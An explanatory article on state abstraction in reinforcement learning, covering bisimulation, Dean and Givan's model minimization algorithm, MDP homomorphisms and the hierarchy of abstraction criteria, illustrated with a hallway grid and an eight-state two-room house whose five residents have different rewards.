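# How an agent's reward determines which states it can treat as the same

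## What is a state abstraction, and what would make one correct?

Reinforcement learning is the part of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent, such as a program, a robot or an animal, can learn to act well from rewards. At every step, the agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. It tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. A state abstraction is a rule that groups some of the environment's states together, so that the agent sees only which group it is in. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a hiker who wants to get back to camp. The hiker can think of the woods as six places, including the bridge and the camp, and ignore the clouds, the breeze and the exact spot underfoot. Abel adds that those six states would be entirely insufficient for some other problems.

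So a lumping that is harmless for one purpose can ruin an agent's performance for another. To say exactly when a lumping is harmless, we need a model of the environment and a measure of how well an agent does in it.

### Rewards, policies and values

The usual model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define it by five components:

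- a set of states;
- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for every state and action;
- a reward function, which gives the immediate reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state and action are enough to predict what comes next, without the earlier history. The transition probabilities, without the reward, are called the *dynamics*. It helps to separate the dynamics from the reward, even though the definition lists them together as if both belonged to the environment, because two agents can face the same dynamics but have different rewards.

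A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. We compare policies by adding up the rewards they bring, with a reward that arrives after t steps multiplied by γ^t, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 after one step and about 0.35 after ten. The smaller γ is, the more the agent concentrates on immediate rewards. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that practitioners commonly choose a γ close to 1.

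The *value* of a state under a policy π is the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows π:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \cdots \;\middle|\; \text{start in } s\,\right]$$

Here R₀ is the reward for the first action, R₁ is the reward for the second, and so on. The symbol 𝔼 means the average over random outcomes and the policy's choices of action.

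The *action value*, written Q, is the same quantity when the agent takes a given action a now and follows π afterwards. If no single reward exceeds 1, no value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9. Chi and colleagues recall that a finite MDP always has at least one policy that achieves the highest possible value from every state. Such a policy is called optimal, and an agent that knows its action values can act optimally by picking the action with the highest action value in each state.

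In Abel's second example, an agent in a wide, empty hallway, drawn as a grid, has to reach the far end. It can step forward, back, left or right. Suppose that stepping onto the last row gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, that every other step gives 0, and that γ = 0.9. The optimal value of a cell is then 1 if it is one step from the end, 0.9 if it is two steps away, and 0.81 if it is three. From two steps away, stepping forward has an action value of 0.9, while a sidestep has an action value of 0.81 because it leaves the agent still two steps from the end.

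### Grouping states

Formally, a state abstraction is a function φ that maps each state of the original MDP (a *ground* state) to an abstract state. Several ground states may map to the same abstract state. Congeduti and Oliehoek (2022) point out in *A Cross-Field Review of State Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes* that choosing such a function is a practical way of choosing a *partition*, which divides all the states into non-overlapping groups, or *blocks*. In the hallway, the obvious partition puts all cells of a row into one block. The agent then knows how far it has come, but not how far left or right it is.

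One partition is *finer* than another, and a *refinement* of it, if each of its blocks lies inside a block of the other. The other is then *coarser*. The finest partition puts each state in its own block, and the coarsest puts all states in a single block. Many pairs of partitions are not comparable in this way. For example, dividing the hallway by rows is neither finer nor coarser than dividing it by columns. Such a pair still has a *common refinement*, the coarsest partition that separates any two states separated by either partition. For rows and columns, this is the full grid, with each cell in its own block.

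An agent might group states partly because it then needs less data. To learn the dynamics by experiment, it has to try each action in each state repeatedly and count where it ends up, which is how the simplest model-based method that Chi and colleagues describe works. Suppose the hallway is five cells wide and twenty long. With 100 states and 4 actions, trying each combination 50 times takes 20,000 trials. Grouping the cells by row leaves 20 states, so the agent needs only 4,000 trials to try each combination as often. Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015), in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe reducing the model's complexity when data are scarce as a common use of abstraction.

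Storage shrinks faster, because a full table of transition probabilities needs an entry for every combination of state, action and next state, which is 40,000 entries for the grid and 1,600 for the rows. Planning also takes less computation, because the standard algorithms sweep repeatedly through the whole table. Other problems can have far more states than the hallway. When a state is a combination of independent facts, each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states, so thirty of them give more than a billion.

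Grouping states may stop the process from being Markov. Suppose the agent merges the cells of a single row and keeps all the other cells separate. A step forward from the merged block leads to a cell in the next row, but which cell depends on the column, which the agent no longer sees. Its history now matters, because an agent that remembered where it entered the row could predict the next cell better than one that did not. We can restore an MDP by giving each ground state in a block a weight, with the weights in a block adding up to 1, and using them to average the transitions and rewards. But Congeduti and Oliehoek warn that the resulting process can differ completely from the real one.

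Merging the cells within every row removes the difficulty, because a step forward from any cell in a row leads to the next row. Congeduti and Oliehoek state the general condition that, for each action, all states in a block must have the same probability of reaching each block. A partition that meets this condition is called *homogeneous*. The condition concerns only the dynamics, not the reward.

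### What "losing nothing" can mean

Correctness is only part of what one wants from an abstraction. Abel (2019), in *A Theory of State Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning*, also requires that it make learning and planning fast, lead to solutions good enough for the original problem, and take a realistic amount of data and computation to find. Considering speed alone would favour putting all states in a single block, while considering solution quality alone would favour no grouping, because an agent that keeps every state separate can never be misled by a merger. The goal is therefore the coarsest partition that loses nothing important. Researchers have defined "important" in different ways, three of which matter most. Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026), in *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, suggest sorting the criteria by which aspects of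 the system's behaviour they preserve.

Under the strictest standard, two states may share a block only if every action brings the same immediate reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each block. This standard adds a condition on rewards to homogeneity. The agent can then predict its reward and its block at each step of any plan. Merging the hallway's rows meets this standard. Researchers call such an abstraction a model-irrelevance abstraction, and they call the relation between the states it may merge bisimulation.

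A weaker requirement is that merged states agree in their action values. Suppose that, whatever the agent does, one state gives a reward of 0.9 immediately and nothing afterwards, while another gives nothing immediately, 1 on the next step, and nothing after that. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, every action in either state has a value of 0.9. An agent that merges the two states still values every action correctly, although it can no longer predict when the reward will come. This merger depends on γ, because with γ = 0.5 the delayed reward is worth only 0.5 and the action values no longer match. A merger that preserves rewards and transitions is safe for any γ, since neither depends on it.

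**The best action.** A still weaker standard requires only that merged states have the same best action. In the hallway, the best action in every cell is to go forward, so the agent may merge all the cells. It would still walk straight to the end, but it could not tell how far away the end was or whether the walk was worth starting.

These standards are nested. In 2006 Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman set out five criteria for state abstractions. From strictest to loosest, they include preserving the action values under every policy, the action values under the optimal policy, the best action and its value, and the best action alone. Abel restates their theorem that any abstraction that satisfies a stricter criterion also satisfies the looser ones. A looser criterion therefore allows every merger that a stricter one allows, and possibly more.

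*Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by the same three researchers, Walsh, Li and Littman, shows how much the number of states can depend on what the abstraction has to preserve. Its example is a small grid world whose states record a position (X and Y), a colour and a counter, where the colour and the counter can each take d values. One action changes the colour and another changes the counter. Changing the counter always gives a reward of −1, while changing the colour gives a lower reward the higher the colour already is. To preserve the optimal action values, the agent has to keep X, Y and the colour, because the colour affects the reward for changing it, even if the agent never has a reason to do so. It needs only X and Y to preserve the best action and its value, and only X to preserve the best action alone. With no abstraction, the number of states grows with d². Keeping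 the colour but dropping the counter makes it grow with d, and dropping both makes it independent of d.

The loosest criterion does not guarantee that an agent reasoning only about the blocks will find a good policy, even when one exists in terms of those blocks. When Walsh and colleagues planned with X alone, standard algorithms returned a policy that was suboptimal in the original world, even though the best policy depends only on X. All the stricter criteria give that guarantee for planning. So an abstraction is correct only relative to what it has to preserve, and a claim that two states are interchangeable is incomplete without that information. Of the three standards, preserving rewards and transitions is the natural one to begin with, because it assumes least about how the agent will plan.

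### A house with eight states

The hallway example has one fixed goal. The next example varies the goal and keeps the dynamics fixed. A resident of a two-room house is in either the kitchen or the bedroom, and a lamp and a radio are each on or off, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. The resident has two actions. "Move" takes it to the other room, and "press" works the switch in its current room. The kitchen switch toggles the lamp, and the bedroom switch toggles the radio. All transitions are deterministic.

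In the table, K or B stands for the room, the first digit for the lamp and the second for the radio, where 1 means on and 0 means off. So K10 means the kitchen with the lamp on and the radio off.

| State | After Move | After Press |
|---|---|---|
| K00 | B00 | K10 |
| K01 | B01 | K11 |
| K10 | B10 | K00 |
| K11 | B11 | K01 |
| B00 | K00 | B01 |
| B01 | K01 | B00 |
| B10 | K10 | B11 |
| B11 | K11 | B10 |

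The table fully specifies the dynamics. We will consider five possible residents, one at a time. Each has a discount factor of 0.9 and receives a reward of 1 on every step that it begins in a state it likes and 0 on every other step, regardless of its action.

| Resident | Receives 1 when | States that pay |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp | the lamp is on | K10, K11, B10, B11 |
| Radio | the radio is on | K01, K11, B01, B11 |
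| Kitchen | it is in the kitchen | K00, K01, K10, K11 |
| Matching | lamp and radio are both on or both off | K00, K11, B00, B11 |
| Indifferent | never | none |

Which states each resident can treat as the same without harm depends on the dynamics as well as on the reward in the middle column. The lamp resident's reward mentions only the lamp, but it can change the lamp only from the kitchen, so it also has to keep track of whether it is in the kitchen. The matching resident's reward mentions both appliances, which suggests that it has more to keep track of than the lamp resident does. Whether it does depends on how Move and Press affect a match.

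This raises two questions. The first is whether different goals require different groupings. If the coarsest safe partition for the lamp resident differs from the coarsest safe partition for the kitchen resident, then neither is the one right way to divide up the house, and anyone who calls two of its states "the same" has to say for whom. (Whether such a category can still be a fact about the world is a separate question, close to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett discussed as "real patterns".) The second is whether any grouping serves all goals. Keeping all eight states apart would, but it wouldn't be an abstraction, so the question is whether some coarser partition could serve all five residents, and whether it would still serve a sixth whose reward nobody had thought of when drawing it up.

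## How does the reward decide which states may be merged?

The strictest of the three standards requires an abstraction to preserve both rewards and transitions. To state it exactly, write P(C | s, a) for the probability that action a takes the agent from state s into block C. This is the sum of the transition probabilities from s to the members of C. A partition is a *bisimulation* if, for any two states s and t in the same block, for every action a and every block C,

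$$r(s,a) = r(t,a) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(C \mid s,a) = P(C \mid t,a)$$

Strictly, a bisimulation is the relation "is in the same block as", but a partition and its relation carry the same information. Two states are *bisimilar* if some bisimulation puts them in one block. A *model-irrelevance abstraction* is a state abstraction whose blocks meet both conditions. The survey *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) uses "bisimulation" and "model-irrelevance abstraction" for the same thing.

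The second condition refers to the blocks we are trying to find, so the definition lets us check a proposed partition but doesn't give us a way to find one. Keeping every state separate always passes the check. We want the coarsest partition that passes.

A seemingly simpler condition leaves out the blocks and requires only that two states yield the same rewards, with the same probabilities, for every fixed sequence of actions. Castro, Panangaden and Precup compare bisimulation with a condition of this kind in *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. Their condition, *trace equivalence*, is based on the probabilities of whole sequences of observations once the actions are fixed. They show that how the two are related depends on how much of the state the agent can observe.

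A comparison of fixed plans can miss a difference between states. Suppose any action in state X leads, with equal chances, to one of two rooms, one with the prize behind the left door and the other with it behind the right door. Any action in state Y leads to a third room, where the agent has a 50% chance of finding the prize whichever door it opens. An agent that commits to a door in advance wins half the time from either state, but an agent that looks at the room before choosing can win every time from X and still only half the time from Y. Bisimulation keeps X and Y apart because they lead to different rooms, and the three rooms belong in different blocks.

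### Where the condition comes from

The condition on transitions is older than its use in reinforcement learning. Kemeny and Snell stated it in a 1960 book for Markov chains, which have states and transition probabilities but no actions or rewards. They called a chain *lumpable* if recording only which block it is in at each step still gives a Markov chain, with the same transition probabilities wherever the original chain starts. *Lumpability and Commutativity of Markov Processes* (Tian and Kannan, 2006) restates their theorem that a chain is lumpable exactly when all states in a block have the same total probability of moving into each block. A homogeneous partition of an MDP is one that meets this condition for each action separately.

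Bisimulation comes from the theory of concurrent programs, where Robin Milner used it to define when two processes behave alike. Larsen and Skou (1989), in *Bisimulation Through Probabilistic Testing (Preliminary Report)*, extended it to probabilistic processes. The later journal article, *Bisimulation through probabilistic testing* (1991), shows that an experimenter can distinguish processes that are not bisimilar by testing them. In this literature, the initial distinctions between states are properties that an observer can check, and in an MDP the reward replaces these properties. Thomas Dean and Robert Givan brought the method to MDPs in 1997. Givan, Dean and Greig later recast it in terms of bisimulation in a 2003 paper, which Castro and colleagues credit for the definition.

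### Splitting blocks until nothing is left to split

Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, find the coarsest partition by starting with one that is too coarse and refining it. Their algorithm adapts a known method for shrinking automata, and it works as follows:

1. Put two states in the same block if every action brings the same immediate reward in both.
2. Look for a block C whose states differ in their probability of moving into some block B under some action. Such a block is *unstable*.
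3. Split C into the largest groups of states that agree on that probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no block is unstable.

The process has to stop, because each split adds at least one block and there cannot be more blocks than states. It also never has to undo a split. Suppose that states p and q have different chances of moving into block B. Even if later splits cut B into pieces, p and q cannot share a block at the end, because they would then have the same chance of reaching each piece, and therefore the same chance of reaching B. The algorithm can therefore split any unstable block as soon as it finds one. Dean and Givan show that the number of splits grows in proportion to the number of blocks in the final partition, and the number of checks in proportion to the square of that number. Neither count depends on the number of states in the original model, although handling large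 blocks can be computationally demanding in other ways.

Their example has eight states, described by three yes-or-no facts A, B and C. The reward is 1 when A holds and 0 otherwise. Under the action they consider, B holds on the next step with probability 0.7, whatever the current state. Whether A holds next depends on B, but only if A does not hold now. C affects neither A nor B. The algorithm starts with two blocks, A and not-A. Within not-A, the chance of reaching A depends on B, so the algorithm splits that block in two. All three blocks are now stable, so it stops. The final blocks ignore C and distinguish states by B only when A does not hold.

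Dean and Givan's first theorem states that every initial partition has exactly one coarsest homogeneous refinement, so the algorithm reaches the same partition whatever order it makes its splits in. They derive the theorem by analysing the algorithm, but we can also argue for it directly. Given any two homogeneous refinements of the initial partition, we link two states whenever they share a block in either. We then form new blocks, each containing all the states connected to one another by a chain of links.

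Each new block is a union of blocks of the first refinement and also a union of blocks of the second. Two linked states share a block in at least one of the refinements, so they have the same chance of reaching each block of that refinement, and hence each new block. This chance is therefore the same for every state in a chain, so the new partition is homogeneous too. It also refines the initial partition, because no link joins two states that the initial partition separates. Any two homogeneous refinements therefore have a third that is at least as coarse as both, and combining all of them in this way leaves a single coarsest one.

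This theorem shows that, under the strictest standard, the reward and the dynamics together allow only one coarsest partition of the states. If two agents share both but settle on different coarsest partitions, at least one of them is wrong.

### Why a solution for the blocks is a solution for the states

Once the algorithm stops, the blocks can serve as the states of a smaller MDP. All members of a block have the same rewards and the same chances of reaching each block, so the smaller MDP uses these shared values. If the members differed, their values would have to be averaged, and the result would depend on how each member was weighted. Here the weights make no difference. Dean and Givan proved that an exact solution of this *reduced MDP* gives an exact solution of the original. The agent looks up the block of its current state and takes the best action for that block.

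When an agent has one step left, the most it can get depends only on its immediate reward, which is the same throughout a block. With two steps left, it depends on the immediate reward and the chances of reaching each block, which are also the same throughout a block. Since all states in a block have the same one-step value, they have the same two-step value too. The same reasoning extends to any number of steps. With a discount factor below 1, these values approach the values for an endless future as the number of steps grows, so those are also uniform within each block. Ravindran and Barto (2001) use a similar induction to prove a more general result in *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*.

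This guarantee can fail if the algorithm splits blocks too little, but extra splitting is safe. Dean and Givan prove that if each step splits a block at least as finely as required, the algorithm ends with a reduced MDP whose solutions are optimal in the original. The only drawback of extra splitting is that the reduced model is larger than it needs to be.

### The five residents

We can now run the algorithm on the two-room house. The lamp resident receives a reward whenever the lamp is on, so its initial partition has two blocks, lamp on (K10, K11, B10, B11) and lamp off (K00, K01, B00, B01). Move never changes the lamp, so it causes no split. Press turns the lamp off from K10 and K11, but from B10 and B11 it works the radio and leaves the lamp on. The "on" block is therefore unstable, and the algorithm splits it by room. The "off" block splits in the same way, because Press turns the lamp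 on from the kitchen but not from the bedroom.

This leaves four blocks, one for each combination of lamp and room. From any state, Move leads to the other room with the lamp unchanged, and the result of Press depends only on the room and the lamp. Every block is now stable, so the resident can ignore the radio but still needs to keep track of the room.

In the reduced MDP, having the lamp on is worth 10 in either room, since the resident can keep it on for ever and 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Being in the kitchen with the lamp off is worth 9, because the resident gets nothing now and then has the lamp on from the next step. Being in the bedroom with the lamp off is worth 8.1, because the resident must first walk to the kitchen. These values, and the policy that goes with them, are exactly right for all eight original states. The two "on" blocks have the same value, but the algorithm keeps them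 apart because Press would turn the lamp off in one of them and not in the other. (An agent that only had to preserve its best action and the value of that action could merge them.)

The radio resident's case is the same with the rooms exchanged. The kitchen resident starts with two blocks, the kitchen and the bedroom. Move always leads from one block to the other and Press always stays in the same block, so the algorithm stops without splitting either.

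The matching resident also starts with two blocks, one where the lamp and radio are in the same position and one where they are in different positions. Move changes neither appliance. Press changes exactly one of them in either room, so it always turns a match into a mismatch and vice versa. Both blocks are therefore stable from the start. The indifferent resident starts with all eight states in one block, and no action leads out of it.

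| Resident | Number of blocks | Coarsest partition that preserves rewards and transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 4 | {K00, K01}, {K10, K11}, {B00, B01}, {B10, B11} |
| Radio | 4 | {K00, K10}, {K01, K11}, {B00, B10}, {B01, B11} |
| Kitchen | 2 | {K00, K01, K10, K11}, {B00, B01, B10, B11} |
| Matching | 2 | {K00, K11, B00, B11}, {K01, K10, B01, B10} |
| Indifferent | 1 | all eight states |

The matching resident needs only half as many blocks as the lamp resident, even though the matching resident's reward depends on two appliances and the lamp resident's depends on one. So the number of facts in a reward doesn't determine how much an agent has to keep track of.

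The kitchen partition is coarser than the lamp partition. A lamp resident always knows which room it is in, so it could recover the kitchen resident's distinctions by ignoring the lamp. The lamp and matching partitions each separate states that the other merges. The matching resident can treat K00 and K11 as the same, but the lamp resident has to separate them because the lamp is off in one and on in the other. The lamp resident can treat K00 and K01 as the same, but the matching resident has to separate them. Merging blocks therefore cannot turn the lamp resident's four blocks into the matching resident's two, or those two into the four. Each resident has the coarsest partition that is correct for its reward.

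### What the dynamics fix and what the reward chooses

The house is small enough to list every partition that any resident could end up with. There are 4,140 ways to partition eight states, but only ten of them are homogeneous under Move and Press. One has a single block, three have two blocks, five have four, and one keeps all eight states separate. Two of the two-block partitions are the kitchen and matching partitions. The third groups states by whether an odd or even number of these statements are true: the resident is in the bedroom, the lamp is on, the radio is on.

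These ten partitions depend only on the dynamics. The right one for a given reward is the coarsest that separates all states with different rewards. The plain division into lamp on and lamp off is not among the ten, so the lamp resident could not stop there. Each of the ten is right for some reward, such as one that takes a different value in each block of the partition. A resident with that reward has to keep the blocks apart and needs nothing finer. The same argument works in any MDP, so the homogeneous partitions are exactly the possible results of the algorithm.

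This selection depends only on which states have equal rewards. A sixth resident that received 1 whenever the lamp was off would start from the same two blocks as the lamp resident and end with the same four, so agents with opposite goals can agree on which states are the same. Raising the lamp resident's reward from 1 to 100 would not change its partition either. The lamp and matching residents disagree on which states are the same, even though both receive a reward in some states, such as K11.

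The dynamics also include the agent's available actions. If we took Press away from the lamp resident, the lamp would never change. The division into lamp on and lamp off would then be stable, and the resident would no longer need to know which room it was in. The reward would be the same, but the set of candidates would be larger. A statement about which states an agent can merge therefore has to specify the agent's actions as well as its reward.

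When all states start in a single block, as they do for the indifferent resident, every action from every state leads to that block with probability 1, so there is nothing to split. This is true of any MDP, however complicated its dynamics. Transitions can only spread an existing distinction from one part of the state space to another, as when the difference between lamp on and lamp off leads to a difference between kitchen and bedroom. In Dean and Givan's framework, the first distinction comes from the initial partition, and their theorem about a unique coarsest refinement holds for any initial partition, whether or not it comes from a reward. In classical planning, for example, they suggest starting with two blocks, the states that satisfy the goal and the states that do not.

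### Relevant facts and relevant blocks

Some methods for simplifying MDPs keep only the features of a situation that are relevant to the goal. In *Abstraction and Approximate Decision Theoretic Planning*, Dearden and Boutilier describe each state by a list of facts. Their method starts with the facts that matter most for the reward, adds any fact that can influence one already kept, and deletes the rest. Dean and Givan show that an earlier method by Dearden and Boutilier is equivalent to the minimization algorithm with one restriction: when it splits one group of states by a fact, it must split every group by that fact.

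The restriction does no harm to the lamp resident. Its reward depends on the lamp, which the room influences, and those two facts give the same four blocks as before. The matching resident's reward depends on the lamp and the radio, and the room influences both, so the list contains every fact in the house and the resident has to keep all eight states. The solution is still optimal, since splitting too much is safe, but the model is four times as large as necessary.

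The result also depends on which facts we use to describe the house. Suppose we describe each state by the room, the lamp and whether the lamp and radio match. This identifies the same eight states, because the radio's position follows from the lamp's position and whether the two match. The matching resident's reward then depends only on the match, which Press changes in the same way in either room. The feature-based method therefore keeps only the match and finds the two blocks. Dean and Givan warn that this method is quite sensitive to how the problem is written down. Bisimulation doesn't depend on how we describe the states, because it is defined only in terms of rewards and transition probabilities.

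But arbitrary blocks are harder to use in large problems, where nobody can list all the states and each block needs a compact description. Dean and Givan consider descriptions in the form of logical formulas, such as "A is false and B is true". They prove that finding the coarsest partition is then NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. The difficulty comes from keeping the formulas as simple as possible. Splitting by whole facts avoids this problem, but it may keep too many states.

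### States that match once the actions are renamed

Bisimulation depends on the names of the actions, though not on the names of the states. Suppose the resident of the house has two buttons in place of Move and Press. In the kitchen, button 1 takes it to the other room and button 2 works the switch. In the bedroom, the buttons are the other way round. The resident can still do exactly what it could before. But button 1 now preserves a match when pressed in the kitchen and destroys it when pressed in the bedroom, so the matching partition is no longer homogeneous. The algorithm has to split both blocks by room, and the matching resident now needs four blocks instead of two.

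Ravindran and Barto give a similar example of a square grid whose goal lies on the diagonal from south-west to north-east. Two cells, A and B, are mirror images across this diagonal. Going east from A has the same effect as going north from B, since both lead one step closer to the goal and to cells that are again mirror images. But going east from A doesn't have the same effect as going east from B, so Dean and Givan's method treats the grid as irreducible.

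Ravindran and Barto's solution is to allow the agent to rename its actions differently in each state. They use an *MDP homomorphism*, which consists of a function f from states to abstract states and, for each state s, a function g_s from the actions available there to abstract actions. The abstract model has to reproduce the original rewards and transitions after the renaming:

$$r'\big(f(s),\, g_s(a)\big) = r(s,a) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P'\big(f(s') \mid f(s),\, g_s(a)\big) = P\big([s'] \mid s,a\big)$$

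Here r′ and P′ are the rewards and transition probabilities of the abstract model, and [s′] is the block of all states that f maps to the same abstract state as s′. If every g_s leaves the actions unchanged, these are the conditions for a bisimulation. In the house with two buttons, we can map "button 1 in the kitchen" and "button 2 in the bedroom" to one abstract action, "keep things as they are", and the other two combinations to "change one appliance". The matching resident then needs only two abstract states again.

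Ravindran and Barto prove that each state-action pair has the same optimal value as its image in the abstract model. They also show how to turn an optimal policy for the abstract model into one for the original. The agent picks an abstract action and then carries out an ordinary action that maps to it, choosing with equal probability if there are several. Finding the smallest possible abstract model can take too much computation, and Ravindran and Barto note that practitioners often settle for one that is just much smaller than the original.

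The partition that the minimization algorithm finds is the coarsest only if an action has to keep its name across a block. This requirement is natural for some agents, but others constantly meet situations that differ only in which action plays which role. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, argues that this is often the rule rather than the exception, and gives the example of walking. "Advance the free leg" is a command to the right leg when the left foot is planted, and to the left leg when the right foot is planted. A walker that can rename its actions may treat the two positions as one when it plans its route, and has to know which foot is on the ground only when it turns the plan into a movement.

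## Must an agent keep a full model, or only what its choices need?

A bisimulation lets an agent predict its rewards under any plan, including plans it would never follow. An agent that only needs to act well may be able to keep a smaller model. The lamp example suggests this, since the minimization algorithm separates the resident's two lamp-on cases only because of what Press would do in the kitchen, where a sensible resident would not press.

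### Five things an abstraction can preserve

Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, define the five criteria mentioned earlier. Write Q^π(s, a) for the action value under policy π, Q\*(s, a) for the action value under an optimal policy, and V\*(s) for the largest Q\*(s, a) over all actions. From finest to coarsest, the criteria require all the states in a block to agree on:

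1. the model, meaning the reward of each action and its chance of leading to each block;
2. Q^π(s, a) for every action and every policy;
3. Q\*(s, a) for every action;
4. a best action and its value, so that some action is best in all of them and V\*(s) is the same;
5. a best action alone.

The criteria differ in which questions the agent can still answer. An agent that keeps the model can forecast when its rewards will arrive. If it keeps only Q^π for every policy, it can compare policies but may not know when the rewards will arrive. If it keeps only Q\*, it knows how much a single mistake would reduce its return, provided it acts optimally from then on. If it keeps only the best action and its value, it knows what return to expect from acting optimally, but not how much it would lose by making a mistake. If it keeps only the best action, it knows what to do but not what return to expect.

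The ordering holds only if "every policy" in the second criterion means every policy that acts the same way throughout a block. Suppose the lamp resident presses whenever the radio is on and moves whenever it is off. From K01 it lights the lamp on every other step, while from K00 it walks back and forth in the dark forever. These two states are bisimilar, but this policy gives them different values because it reacts to the radio.

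The table below gives the lamp resident's optimal action values for a discount factor of 0.9. Each row covers two states because the radio doesn't affect these values.

| Situation | Q\* for Move | Q\* for Press | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, lamp on | 10 | 9.1 | Move |
| Bedroom, lamp on | 10 | 10 | either |
| Kitchen, lamp off | 7.29 | 9 | Press |
| Bedroom, lamp off | 8.1 | 7.29 | Move |

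The 9.1, for example, is a reward of 1 now plus 0.9 times 9, the value of standing in the kitchen with the lamp off. All four rows differ, so preserving Q\* takes four blocks, the same number as preserving the model. Preserving the best action and its value takes three, because the two lamp-on rows can merge. Preserving only the best action takes two, one for the kitchen with the lamp off, where the resident should press, and one for the other three states.

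| Resident | Model | Q for every policy | Optimal Q | Best action and value | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Radio | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Kitchen | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Matching | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Indifferent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

So a looser criterion doesn't help with the kitchen or matching residents, but it helps much more in the grid world of Walsh and colleagues, described earlier. If the colour and the counter can each take ten values, there are 100 states for every position. The Q\* criterion reduces these to ten, and the criterion of best action and value reduces them to one.

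Under the strictest criterion, the reward and the dynamics fix a single coarsest partition that preserves the model, but the loosest criterion can allow more than one. In the bedroom with the lamp on, both actions are best, so this case can join either the block for moving or the block for pressing. Both choices give two blocks, and neither partition refines the other. Two lamp residents could therefore reach different coarsest partitions, both correct, unless they also agreed on a rule for breaking ties.

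### Planning with a model that is wrong

The earlier pair of states, which differ only in when they give a reward, can meet the second criterion without being bisimilar. If one gives a reward of 9 now and the other gives 10 on the next step, both have a value of 9 under every policy when the discount factor is 0.9.

If an agent merges them, it has to average their rewards and transitions, as we saw earlier. Give the state that pays at once a weight of w and the other 1 − w. The merged state then pays 9w and has a chance of 1 − w of leading on to the state that pays 10. Its value is

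$$9w + 0.9\,(1-w)\times 10 = 9$$

for any w. With equal weights, the agent's model forecasts a first reward of 4.5, which neither state ever pays, and still gives the right value.

The same cancellation happens in general. Let w(s) be the weight of state s in its block x, and let φ(s′) be the block of the next state s′. An agent that plans with the merged model looks for values V̄ such that, with

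$$\bar Q(x,a) = \sum_{s \in x} w(s)\Big[\,r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bar V(\phi(s'))\Big],$$

each V̄(x) is the largest Q̄(x, a) over all actions. Suppose the true values V\* are the same throughout every block, and try them as V̄. The expression in square brackets is then exactly Q\*(s, a), so Q̄(x, a) is an average of the true action values in the block. For an action that is best throughout the block, this average equals V\*. For any other action it cannot be higher, since no action value in the block exceeds V\*. The true values therefore solve the merged problem, and with a discount factor below 1 the solution is unique. (If some state has zero weight, an action that is bad only there can tie with the best one, so every weight should be positive.)

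This argument relies only on the fourth criterion, that states in the same block share a best action and a value. The first three criteria imply the fourth, so planning over the blocks is safe under every criterion except the fifth. Walsh and colleagues add that the fourth gives the smallest models that guarantee optimal planning.

Hao, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation*, point out that the sequence of blocks, actions and rewards stays Markov when the abstraction preserves the model, but may not under the looser criteria. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) shows that near-optimal performance is sometimes guaranteed even when the process isn't Markov, and that dropping this requirement lets an agent merge significantly more states.

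Splitting blocks further can break the Markov property. If the lamp resident merges K00 with K01 but keeps the other six states separate, Move leads from the merged block to B00 or B01, depending on the radio, which the resident no longer sees. The partition therefore doesn't preserve the model, even though the two merged states are bisimilar. A case like this may be why *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* claims that model irrelevance implies bisimulation but not the other way round. The merger still preserves Q\*, since splitting a block can't introduce differences in value between states that stay together.

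### When knowing the best action is not enough

To see how planning fails under the fifth criterion, take the lamp resident's two blocks. The larger one contains the bedroom with the lamp off and both lamp-on cases. Give the dark bedroom a weight of one half and the two lamp-on cases a quarter each, with the radio states sharing these weights equally. The merged model is then:

| Block | Action | Reward | Chance of the dark kitchen next | Chance of the larger block next |
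|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger block | Move | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Larger block | Press | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Dark kitchen | either | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In this model, the dark kitchen gives no reward and always leads back to the larger block, so it is worth only 0.9 times as much as that block. The resident should avoid it, and Press leads there less often than moving does. Always pressing in the larger block gives it a value of 0.5/0.1225, or about 4.08, while always moving gives 0.5/0.145, or about 3.45, so the planner chooses Press. If the resident is in the bedroom with the lamp off, it then presses the radio switch forever and stays in the dark, earning 0 instead of a possible 8.1.

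In the real house, walking from the dark bedroom to the dark kitchen raises the value from 8.1 to 9. In the merged model the same step lowers the value, because the dark bedroom's value there includes some of the reward that the resident gets when the lamp is on. The planner therefore avoids the dark kitchen. Move leads there from the dark bedroom and Press leads there from the lit kitchen, so the planner prefers Press whenever the dark bedroom has more weight than the lit kitchen. With equal weights the two actions tie. The best policy can be written in terms of the two blocks, but the resident can't work out from the blocks alone which weights would lead it to that policy.

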